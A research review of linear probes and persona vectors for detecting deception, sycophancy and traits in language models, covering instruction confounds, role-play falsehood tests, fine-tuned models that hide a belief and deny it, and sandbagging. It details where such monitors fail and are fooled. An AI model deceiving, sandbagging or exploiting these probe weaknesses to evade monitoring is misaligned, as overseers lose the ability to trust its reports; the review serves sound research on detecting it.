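A judgement probe usually uses the activation at one token, just before the model gives its verdict on a supplied statement, while a persona vector uses activations averaged over whole answers that the model writes under two opposed instructions. The average leaves out the system prompt's tokens, but those tokens still influence the activations in the answer. An answer token's activation may therefore contain a trace of the instruction "you are evil" as well as whatever makes the sentence itself evil.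 Both differ between the two sets of answers, so subtracting one average from the other keeps both.

The judge makes it harder to separate the trait in the text from the instruction. Suppose axis 1 is the trait and axis 2 is the instruction. Evil answers after an evil instruction lie at (1, 1), and kind answers after a kind instruction lie at (−1, −1). The persona vector is the difference between them, (2, 2), which gives them scores of 4 and −4. If the model receives the evil instruction and refuses, its answer lies at (−1, 1) and scores 0, halfway between the two groups, although the text is as kind as any of the kind answers. An experimenter could use refusals like this one to tell the two axes apart, but the filter in step 4 removes them.

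*Neural Transparency* (2025) shows how closely persona scores can follow the prompt. It tests five levels of each trait, with five system prompts per level. For empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, the level written in the prompt explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the score. For sycophancy and encouragement it explained just over half, and for hallucination only 34%. This is a good result for predicting what a system prompt will do, but it doesn't show whether the score comes from the instruction or from the behaviour, since the prompts are supposed to change both.

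Anthropic found that the vectors activate before the answer begins and predict the persona the model will adopt, so a monitor could use them to intervene early. But at that point the model has not written any evil text, and the prompt may have asked for some. The early signal could therefore again reflect the instruction, the model's preparation for its answer, or both.

The exact wording of the instructions seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) varied which language model wrote the opposed prompts and found that vectors for LLaMA-3-8B still steered well when a small open model wrote the prompts. This rules out dependence on one model's phrasing, but all the prompt sets asked for the same traits, so the vectors could still depend on the instruction to show the trait.

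An instruction may also ask for a way of speaking along with the trait. In the evil description of Alex in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, he speaks "with a quiet malice". A model that follows this description may write like a stage villain, and the judge will give the answer a high score for evil. A direction taken from such answers could respond to melodrama and miss an evil plan written like a business memo.

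### The same trait in different characters

Persona vectors are usually extracted from an ordinary assistant with a trait added. The trait may not have the same direction when a monitor uses the vector on an assistant that is playing someone else.

A change of character alone doesn't have to matter. Suppose a character shifts every activation by o, and the trait adds t to answers that show it and subtracts t from answers that lack it. The persona vector for this character is

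(o + t) − (o − t) = 2t.

If playing a character only adds a fixed shift to the activations, that shift cancels when activations without the trait are subtracted from activations with it, because the character is the same in both. Every character then yields the same trait vector. If the vectors differ by more than sampling noise, the character must change how the trait affects the activations.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, re-extracted trait vectors under different prompted personas. According to its abstract, the same trait, such as assertiveness, is represented differently depending on the active persona, and the differences are consistent across traits and personas. They also correspond to differences in how well probes work and in the effects of steering.

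Such a result may mean that the model represents assertiveness differently for each character. Or the representation may be the same and only the answers differ, because an assertive pirate and an assertive librarian say different things, and a difference of means over whole answers includes that content. Testing the second explanation would require vectors from answers with matched content. Either explanation supports the warning in the abstract that a standard probe may degrade as the model moves away from its usual assistant persona.

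The assistant axis measures how far a model's persona has moved from the assistant. Anthropic had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters and recorded an average activation for each. The axis is the difference between the assistant's activations and the average over the other characters. It aligns closely with the direction along which the characters' activations vary most. Evaluators, consultants and analysts are near the assistant's end, while ghosts, hermits and leviathans are far from it.

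One would therefore expect a probe trained on the assistant to fail sooner for a ghost than for a consultant. But the axis gives each character only one number, its distance from the assistant. A ghost and a hermit can be equally far from the assistant but express assertiveness differently, so the probe still needs to be tested on each character. Some directions appear to work for many characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that a preference direction trained on the assistant steered the choices of all six personas it tested, though that direction may track compliance with the persona prompt.

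### When the user shows the trait

A role framing changes both the speaker and the instruction. The LessWrong post *The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models* tries to isolate the speaker. It extracts an ordinary persona vector from answers in which the model shows or suppresses a trait. It then puts the same answers, word for word, into the user's turn after the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and lets the model reply. The "user persona vector" is the mean activation difference between the conversations where the user's turn shows the trait and those where it suppresses it. Subtracting this from the model's vector gives what the post calls the "I-and-Thou" vector.

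The model and user vectors were often nearly perpendicular. Noisy vectors could be nearly perpendicular too, as random directions usually are. The post tests for this with split-half reliability, which measures whether vectors extracted separately from two halves of the data agree. It reports that split-half reliability and stability across samples were both high, but gives no values. It also reports that the pattern holds in several model families.

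Reliability shows that something systematic separates the two vectors, but not that the speaker is responsible. The post's claim to have held the content fixed is weaker than it sounds, because the text is identical but its position relative to the activations differs.

| Activations taken from | Model shows the trait | User shows the trait |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the prompt | After the trait instruction and a question, before the text | After the text |
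| The average over the answer | The text itself | The model's reply to the text |

At the end of the prompt, the model's version contains only a request for the trait, while the user's version already contains an example of it. The average over the answer covers, for example, a cruel message in the model's version and a helpful assistant's reaction to one, perhaps apologetic or shocked, in the user's version. Any of these differences could change the direction, even if the model had no separate representation of who is cruel.

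A better-controlled experiment would use the same system prompt for both turns and take activations from the tokens of the cruel message itself. The main differences would then be the speaker label and the surrounding conversation.

The post lists prompt leakage as only partly addressed, because the steering effects may partly reflect traces of the system prompts used to elicit the trait. The effects were strongest with vectors from the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, and very mild with vectors averaged over the answer, whereas the original persona vectors worked best with that average. Leakage might produce this pattern, since the end of the prompt and the start of the answer come soon after the instruction. The pattern could also mean that the model determines how to relate to the user at the start of its reply.

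The other admitted gap is the lack of quantitative evaluation, so the evidence for the steering effects consists of selected examples. LessWrong moderators labeled the post "Insufficient Quality for AI Content". The post also doesn't test whether a probe trained on one speaker works on the other. The near-perpendicular result is a reason to run that test, but on its own it can't establish that models represent their own traits and the user's separately.

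### Persona directions as probes for deception and sycophancy

Despite these confounders, role-derived directions may detect some behaviour better than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe trained on one deception dataset can learn that dataset's topic or format and fail on another. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) proposed using only the few directions along which honest and deceptive characters differ, hoping to discard most features specific to one dataset.

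The main model, Llama 3.2-3B, played eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower, a fact checker and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about disclosure, such as whether to mention serious risks that a favourable summary had left out. Each character's instruction had two versions. For sycophancy, the model played five characters such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five contrasting ones such as a critic and a blunt adviser, with twelve questions.

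For each character, Mahadik and Skapars averaged the layer 14 activations over the tokens in each answer, then over all the character's answers. They subtracted the mean over all characters and applied principal component analysis (PCA). The first component cleanly separated harmful characters from harmless ones, and the default assistant was close to the harmless group.

The separation isn't very surprising, even though PCA doesn't use the labels, because the researchers chose two groups of characters with opposite instructions and asked all of them about the topic on which they differ. Transfer to other data is the harder test. The researchers ran it on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, using the model's own answers throughout.

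Without any further training, the first component and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages both ranked answers in the new datasets better than chance, and did so more consistently than the later components. Another approach trained logistic regression on each activation's projections onto the first three components. Compared with probes on the raw activations, this improved AUROC for most pairs of different training and test datasets, with the largest gains where the raw probe had transferred poorly. Some results got worse, mainly when the training and test data came from the same dataset or the raw probe was already strong.

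This trade-off is expected, because the projection removes many of the features peculiar to a dataset, which help a probe on that dataset and hurt it elsewhere. The raw sycophancy probes fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each cluster and poor transfer between them. The projection improved transfer between the clusters. A combined axis from all the deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped many probes transfer from one behaviour to the other.

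Any projection from thousands of numbers to three makes overfitting harder, even if the directions have nothing to do with deception. The training sets contain only 84 to 599 examples. Mahadik and Skapars therefore included two controls, a random one-dimensional subspace and principal components of the dataset. The principal components are the more demanding control because they also keep directions of large variation but use no characters. Mahadik and Skapars plot both comparisons but base their written conclusion on the advantage over raw activations, which is an easier baseline.

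The smallest test set has 22 examples, 11 of each class. With so few examples, a probe that guesses at random would have an AUROC between about 0.25 and 0.75 in 95% of samples. Individual cells in the transfer tables can therefore be misleading, and the pattern over many pairs is better evidence.

The choice of characters is another source of uncertainty. Mahadik and Skapars explored several families of deceptive personas and found that adding more didn't steadily improve the results. They leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct persona states in the model or how they built the axis. Results on Llama 3-8B broadly agree, but Mahadik and Skapars treat them as secondary because they had used that model's answers to guide the construction.

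These tests also don't rule out the instruction as a confounder. The characters are deceptive because a prompt tells them to be, and one of the deception datasets consists of instructed lies. A direction that partly tracks an instruction to deceive would transfer well between the characters and that dataset. Earlier deception probes trained on role-play scenarios may have the same weakness.

### Text that the model only reads

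Several experiments have tested persona vectors on text that shows the trait without any instruction to do so. A vector that encoded only the instruction would not respond to such text.

Anthropic scored training data that the model hadn't written, using the activations to estimate how far training on each response would push the model towards a trait. The scores predicted which datasets would make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait.

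So the vectors respond to something relevant to the trait in other people's text. But the responses are still in the assistant's turn, and the model may process them much like its own. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) places human-written advice in the assistant's turn and compares Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's activations as it reads the advice with 275 role directions and seven trait directions. The paper notes that this measures how the model reads supplied advice, not the model's own character, and that differences in topic, length or source could also affect the scores.

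The test by Geng and colleagues is closer to passive reading. They collected at least 300 words of dialogue from Wikiquote for each of 256 characters not used in the extraction. They ran these lines through the model and averaged its layer 20 activations over all the tokens. To get a personality profile, they compared this average with each of the 385 trait directions. They then correlated that profile with the one from human ratings.

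The median correlation was 0.328, and the correlation was positive for 94.9% of the characters. The median rose to 0.403 on the 195 traits whose relations to other traits best matched the human data. The correlation on those traits reached 0.77 for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*. The dialogue contains almost no explicit trait words, so the directions can't simply reflect words like "brave" or "cruel" in the text.

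A correlation of 0.328 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in a character's ratings, a real but modest signal. The researchers shuffled the traits 10,000 times, and no shuffle matched the observed median. This test is less strict than it looks because shuffling breaks up traits that go together, and two components account for 59% of the variation among the trait directions, so a profile contains far fewer than 385 independent scores. The test also can't show whether a text fits its own character better than it fits other characters with similar ratings.

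The failures suggest that the scores don't come mainly from the model recognising famous lines and recalling what people think of the speaker. Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined, although people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold, although people see him as a warm companion. Recognition should have helped in both cases. Geng and colleagues conclude that the directions respond to the persona in a character's speech, which can differ from the character's actual personality.

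A character who lies smoothly may sound honest, in which case a direction that tracks manner of speech would miss the lie. The Wikiquote test therefore supports using these directions to measure how a text comes across more than what its speaker intends.

Emotion directions respond similarly to reading, though they come from stories instead of role-play. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The last step reduces confounders unrelated to emotion, and the standard persona-vector method has no equivalent step.

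The resulting directions responded to passages about the corresponding emotion in large collections of documents. They also responded to a user's situation when the message didn't name the feeling. In one test, the user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies, from safe to dangerous. The emotion readings changed with the dose, which would be hard to explain if the directions tracked only particular emotional words.

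Sofroniew and colleagues took these readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. All twelve of their example messages, on subjects from a dead dog to a stolen promotion, activated the "loving" direction, which fits the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. The reading at this token therefore seems to reflect both the user's situation and the coming reply. They also found that the directions don't persistently track the emotions of any one person or character. According to the commentary *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the present speaker and the other speaker. A monitor that uses only the general emotion direction could therefore attribute a user's fear to the assistant.

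## Judgement-based and role-based probes tested on the same role-played answers

To find out whether judgement and role-play lead to the same probe, an experimenter would train one probe on judgements and another on role-played answers, then test each on both kinds of data. Testing a probe on the kind of data it was trained on shows how well a probe can do on that data. If the judgement-trained probe has an AUROC of 0.6 on role-played answers, it may have learned the wrong property, or the answers may be hard for any probe to classify. The role-trained probe's score on the same answers helps to distinguish these two explanations.

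No published study appears to fill all four cells for one concept, though a few come close.

### Partial versions of the four-cell test

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) has a full two-by-two design, but the model answers true-false questions in all four conditions. The system prompt tells the model either to be honest or to lie. In the early and middle layers, probes trained at the last token position under one prompt often stayed up to about 90% accurate under the other. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%, which is almost a complete reversal when there are only two labels. The model is about to answer at that position, so the late layers may already represent the upcoming answer, which is reversed when the model lies.

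In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues compare prefilled statements under two prompts. One is a neutral request for a fact, and the other is the dishonest half of the honesty template by Zou and colleagues. A probe trained under the dishonest prompt had an AUROC of about 0.28 on statements under the neutral prompt.

That figure depends on an unusual choice of labels. Ying and colleagues count a true statement from the dishonest speaker as the lie, because it violates the user's expectation. Labelling both datasets by literal truth flips the probe's direction and changes 0.28 to 0.72, so some information about truth did transfer between the framings. The experimenters also supplied the statements, so the model never generated a false statement in character.

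The third comparison is between instructed lies, where the prompt tells the model to lie, and spontaneous lies, where it only gives the model a reason to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained and tested probes on both in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on spontaneous lies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones. For comparison, a probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.981 on new spontaneous lies.

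The labels may explain this asymmetry. Luikham labelled instructed answers by their instruction and had a language model judge the spontaneous ones. A probe trained on instructed lies can therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies has to detect a difference between lies and honest answers. The prompts contained little information about which answers would be deceptive, since a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token before the answer. Luikham suggests that the judged labels may have reduced reliance on features of the setting, but also that spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, which would make a probe trained on them generalise better.

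The instructed probes were much less accurate at classifying the type of deception. They correctly classified 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions, but 99.5% of the honest answers, so they mostly classified spontaneous lies as honest.

### Falsehoods from fifteen characters

The stress test by von Klinski and colleagues covers the role-played half of the four-cell table in more depth than any of these studies. It applies probes trained on very different data to the same role-played answers. It has no matching test on judgements, so it can't show how much performance a role-trained probe loses on them.

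The data come from 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the real world (such as an astrologer and a conspiracy theorist), five are fictional (such as a British wizard and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*), and five are historical (such as a medieval physician and a phlogiston chemist). Each system prompt describes the character without saying how to answer particular questions. One reads simply "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer."

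Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. Each answer is a short sentence that implies yes or no. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, a model answering as the assistant cites the evidence that it was real, while a model playing a conspiracy theorist says the government faked it. After a language model filtered the set and the first author checked it, 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers remained.

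The models generated the role-played answers themselves, so the answers are on-policy. In related work on whether models believe what they say in a role, Sturgeon and colleagues put the false statements in the user's turn instead. The role-played answers are also unusually clear cases, because von Klinski and colleagues kept a question only if all three models plainly contradicted the facts in character, and they rejected answers with hedges such as "according to". A deployed monitor would also have to handle characters who waver or half agree with the facts.

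### How the earlier probes learn their direction

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat, so their results have nine rows. All nine probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

The passive-reading probe follows Marks and Tegmark and *Truth is Universal*. It uses true and false statements, affirmative and negated, about city locations and Spanish vocabulary, and takes the activation at each statement's last token. In the chat adaptation, the user asks for a fact and the same statements appear in the assistant's turn. The probe then takes the activation at the end-of-turn token, which follows every answer.

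Two other probes use the honesty template from Zou and colleagues, in which a true statement follows either an honest or a dishonest instruction. Zou and colleagues find the probe's direction with principal component analysis. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) uses logistic regression on nearly the same data. Both probes leave out the statement's last five tokens.

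*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also trains on pairs of this kind and concludes that its probes detect intent more than specific content. But the two halves of a pair differ only in the instruction, so intent is one of several possible explanations for what the probes detect.

Another probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is trained on role-play to predict whether the model answered truthfully or deceptively. In each short scenario, a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Here the truthful and deceptive answers differ in content as well as in the prompts before them.

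The "Did you lie?" probe comes closest to a judgement framing because the model has to assess its own previous answer, although the probe's labels come from the instructions the model was given. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave a model one of three instructions: be honest, lie and then confess, or lie and then deny it. They asked it which country a famous city is in, then whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activation at its yes or no. A model told to deny its lie says "no", as an honest one does, so the probe can't rely on that word alone.

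The remaining three probes need little or no role-play. DolusChat, a dataset from Cundy and Gleave, pairs a truthful reply with a dishonest one to the same system prompt and user message, which contain the relevant facts. It is by far the largest training set, with 129,776 replies. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and subtracted the activation of "yes" from that of "no". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did something similar with "Are you being deceptive?", but reversed the expected direction because that had worked better in their experiments.

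For most probes, von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer that gave the best result on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. That rule would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes. The researchers instead chose later layers for these probes based on performance on a separate role-play dataset, which gave those two an advantage.

### When the system prompt reveals the label

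In the original answers, every false statement follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by distinguishing the prompts, without any information about truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* quantifies this problem. Suppose half the answers follow an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, and the model lies at rates d_honest and d_deceptive. The label "the instruction was deceptive" then agrees with the label "the model lied" at a rate of

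½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

If the model lies in 5% of answers under the honest instruction and 80% under the deceptive one, with equal numbers of answers under each, the role-based and judgement-based labels agree on 87.5% of answers. In von Klinski and colleagues' data, the filtering makes these rates 0% and 100%, so the labels agree on every answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* also separates the labels with a control that inserts replies that don't answer the question, so none of them can be a lie. The activations on those replies still allow instruction-trained probes to distinguish the two instructions.

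Even a perfect result can therefore be hard to interpret. *Rift* (2026) trains separate probes on lies about geography, science and history, and tests each on the other two subjects. All six transfers have an AUROC of 1. But every lie follows a prompt that begins by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer follows a short direct question. *Rift* concedes that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

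To remove the clue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers to a question under the same character prompt. For example, a staunch conspiracy theorist now appears to say either that the Moon landing was real or that the government faked it. Only the false answer is on-policy, since the true one comes from the assistant. As a control, they placed both answers under the assistant prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the 15 characters.

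| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character prompt | Both under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| Statements in the assistant's turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Zou's instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
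| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

In the first column of results, the role-play probe is the best of the earlier probes, and six of the nine look usable. Under the shared character prompt, the probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill's instructions drops from 0.862 to 0.438. The "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.901 to 0.328, so it now usually ranks the character's falsehoods as more honest than the facts. The role-play probe drops less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

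Earlier evidence for instruction-trained probes looked strong. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the Goldowsky-Dill version on a different role-play dataset and found an AUROC of 0.963 in Llama 3.3 70B, with lower scores in two Qwen models. The probes' weakness appears only when the true and false answers share a prompt.

The last column makes it unlikely that prefilled text explains the probes' failures in general. Half of the answers under the assistant prompt are also prefilled, yet seven of the nine earlier probes do better there than under the character prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe reaches 0.991. Under the assistant prompt, the true answer is also the likely one and the one that fits the system prompt. The character prompt makes the false answer the likely and fitting one, without changing which sentences are true.

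The DolusChat probe, the most stable of the earlier probes, was trained without a system prompt that revealed the label. Its AUROC under the shared character prompt was 0.901 in Llama, 0.934 in Gemma 3 and 0.955 in Gemma 4. This is good evidence for training with a fixed prompt, although the probe's large training set may also have helped.

A fixed prompt isn't enough, though. The probe trained on statements in the assistant's turn also had a fixed prompt, and it still had an AUROC of 0.885 in Llama but fell to 0.215 in Gemma 4. The passive-reading probe's performance barely changed between the two conditions in any model, but in two models it was weak in both conditions.

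With the same classifier, probes trained on role-play scenarios were more robust than probes trained on bare instructions. Under the shared character prompt, the role-play probe had AUROCs of 0.819, 0.751 and 0.838 in the three models, while Goldowsky-Dill's instruction probe had 0.438, 0.613 and 0.607. This may be because the role-play answers are true or deceptive, which gives the probe something to learn besides the instruction. Performance under separate prompts predicted robustness poorly. In Gemma 3, the AUROC of the probe trained on Zou's instructions dropped from 0.982 under separate prompts to 0.201 under the shared prompt.

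### Likelihood, a character's belief and compliance

Many probes don't follow truth reliably on the shared prompt, but that prompt changes several things at once. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested the probes on the specially built prompts described earlier, which put likelihood, a character's belief and compliance in conflict with truth one at a time.

In one example from the likelihood test, the question of whether 11 is prime comes after 16 rounds of a game that rewards wrong answers. The false answer is more likely in all 100 pairs of this test. The true answer is usually more likely, as it was in 83% of pairs in the original role-play data, so a probe for likelihood would have done well on that data.

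In the likelihood test, each round includes the correct assessment before the model's reply, so a probe could pass by detecting agreement with the prompt, even if it had no access to the model's knowledge of prime numbers.

In the belief test, a persona named Nora privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the experimenters prefill either her answer or the correct one.

In the compliance test, the correct sum is in the wrong kind of brackets. Some prompts demand square brackets and others round ones, so a probe cannot pass or fail based on bracket shape alone. Here are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 1 means that the probe follows truth, and a score near 0 means that it follows the competing property.

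| Training data | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements in the assistant's turn | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou's instructions | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
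| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes confuse honesty with compliance. Eight of the nine score below chance, and the exception is the self-description probe, whose direction also appears to be reversed in the original role-play test. Even the passive-reading probe, whose training data contain no instructions, gives a higher score to a wrong sum in the right brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest might link dishonesty with non-compliance in the activations, which would explain why a probe can confuse the two even when its training data contain no instructions.

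Still, the compliance score poorly predicts which probes fail on role-played answers. DolusChat has the lowest compliance score and, among the earlier probes, the highest score under the shared character prompt. The probe trained on Zou's instructions strongly favours compliant answers in the bracket test, yet it does better when both answers follow the character prompt (0.824) than when both follow the assistant prompt (0.602). If compliance explained its results on the role-play data, that order should be reversed. The model may represent following a formatting rule and staying in character quite differently.

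The three tests are also narrow, with 200 to 400 answers each that are apparently worded very similarly, so a probe can easily get nearly all of them right or wrong for the same reason. In Llama, the "Are you a helpful AI?" probe scores perfectly on the belief test but barely beats chance on the original role-play data. Passing one of these tests is therefore much weaker evidence than failing one, which reveals a dependence that should worry a developer.

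### Training a probe against the confounders

The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues starts with the same kind of statements in the assistant's turn. It adds questions about chemical symbols under a system prompt that requires the wrong answer, somewhat like the "opposite day" prompts other researchers have used in conversations. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The experimenters prefill both "Yes" and "No" and label "Yes" as honest.

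In these examples the true answer does not comply with the prompt, and the model gives the false answer more than 99% of their combined probability. In the ordinary statements, truth does not conflict with the prompt, so logistic regression on the combined data has to find a direction that separates true from false in both. This is the same remedy as in the two-dimensional toy model, where pooling the training data with the role data left only the truth axis.

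The AUROC of 0.976 under the shared character prompt is impressive because the training data contain no conspiracy theorists or astronomers, and the answers that test the wrong-answer prompts are single words. The probe's AUROC is at least 0.900 in all three models, whether or not the answers share a prompt. DolusChat scores higher in one case, with 0.934 against 0.900 in Gemma 3.

Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are less surprising, since von Klinski and colleagues chose the training data to break those correlations, as they acknowledge. The forced wrong answers also resemble the shared character prompt, because in both the truth is unlikely and goes against the system prompt. The character's belief is the only confounder with no direct counterpart in the training data, but several earlier probes also pass that test in Llama.

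In an ablation on Llama, most of the improvement came from moving the probe to a different token. The passive-reading probe had an AUROC of 0.607 under the shared character prompt. Moving it from the statement's last token to the end-of-turn token raised this to 0.898, even without chat formatting in the training data. Adding the formatting lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding the forced wrong answers raised it to 0.975.

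The choice of token therefore accounts for most of the gain over the original probe in Llama. The forced answers raise the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1. They seem to matter much more in Gemma 4, where the new probe has an AUROC of 0.988 under the shared prompt, compared with 0.215 without forced answers.

Fictional characters remain the hardest for the new probe. In Llama, its lowest scores are for the British wizard (0.892) and a citizen of the *Star Trek* Federation (0.894), and in Gemma 3 the wizard's score is only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these consistent worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one.

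The "Did you lie?" probe is another reason for caution about the explanation. In Gemma 4 it scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on the character's belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also separated the original role-played answers perfectly, but it scored 0.171 under the shared character prompt. So a probe can pass all three confounder tests and still rank most of a character's falsehoods above the truth.

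Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain. One may be the perspective from which the model answers the follow-up question. A committed flat-earther who has just called the Earth round might well say that he lied. Nora's prompt only mentions a private belief, so the model may answer questions about her sum as itself rather than as Nora. This would explain the difference between the two results, but nobody has tested it.

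### Whether a character's falsehood is a lie

All these scores use the ordinary assistant as the standard. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, even if it agrees with everything the character believes. They do so for a practical reason, which is that someone told by a chatbot that the Moon landing was a hoax receives the same misinformation whether the model is deceiving them or playing a part.

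This is a sensible standard for a monitor meant to detect when a model has drifted into a harmful persona. It is less suitable for detecting intent to deceive. It would flag a medieval physician's advice in a story, even though the user who asked for the character already knows the advice is out of date.

Cooney and colleagues define lying in the more common way, as asserting something the speaker believes to be false. They warn that role-play prompts may cause a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie. Some of the apparent failures look different under this definition. For example, the "Did you lie?" probe's score in Gemma 4 rises from 0.171 to 0.829 if one labels the shared-prompt answers by the character's beliefs.

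But the "Did you lie?" probe must respond to the default belief, the system prompt, or something correlated with them, as well as to sincerity. In the original data, the assistant sincerely says that the Earth is round, and the flat-earther, if he has adopted the belief, sincerely says that it is flat. A probe that detected only sincerity should be unable to separate these two groups, but this one separates them perfectly in Gemma 4.

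To get lies with a clearer belief behind them, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to behave in hidden ways. One version treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but if the user asks, it denies having any information about their gender. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and no system prompt told the model to lie.

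Detection dropped sharply on these models. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 for the probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill's instructions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning they still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three-quarters of the time, so part of the problem was the threshold.

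The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the gender secret, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the instruction-trained probe stayed near chance. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the "Did you lie?" probe, whereas the instruction-trained probe doesn't detect this kind of lie well even when a prompt causes it.

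### From role-play to sandbagging

Role-trained probes may also fail on deception that involves no character. A small experiment, described in two forum posts, tested this with role-played lies and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. These were two of the experiment's three datasets, all from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the third is about insider trading. The experiment used five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

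Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. When probes were tested on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually scored sandbagging answers as more honest than honest ones.

Reversing the score would give AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, but a monitor's operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse it. The small models were also reading answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, and a 1-billion-parameter model may not detect that another model's answer is deliberately wrong.

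The datasets have very different formats. The role-play dataset contains free dialogue, while the sandbagging dataset contains multiple-choice answers surrounded by reasoning and tags. The second post tests whether averaging activations over the whole response makes a probe sensitive to this difference. It replaces each sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that states the same chosen answer, and compares probes that average over all tokens with probes that average over the last four. The results are for probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging.

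| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

For the original responses, changing the tokens alone moves the result from a strong reversal to slightly better than chance. The fixed sentence improves one probe and worsens the other. This pattern remained after the experimenter corrected an error in how the training conversations were split. Removing only the tags had made little difference in earlier trials, so the tags alone probably don't cause the reversal.

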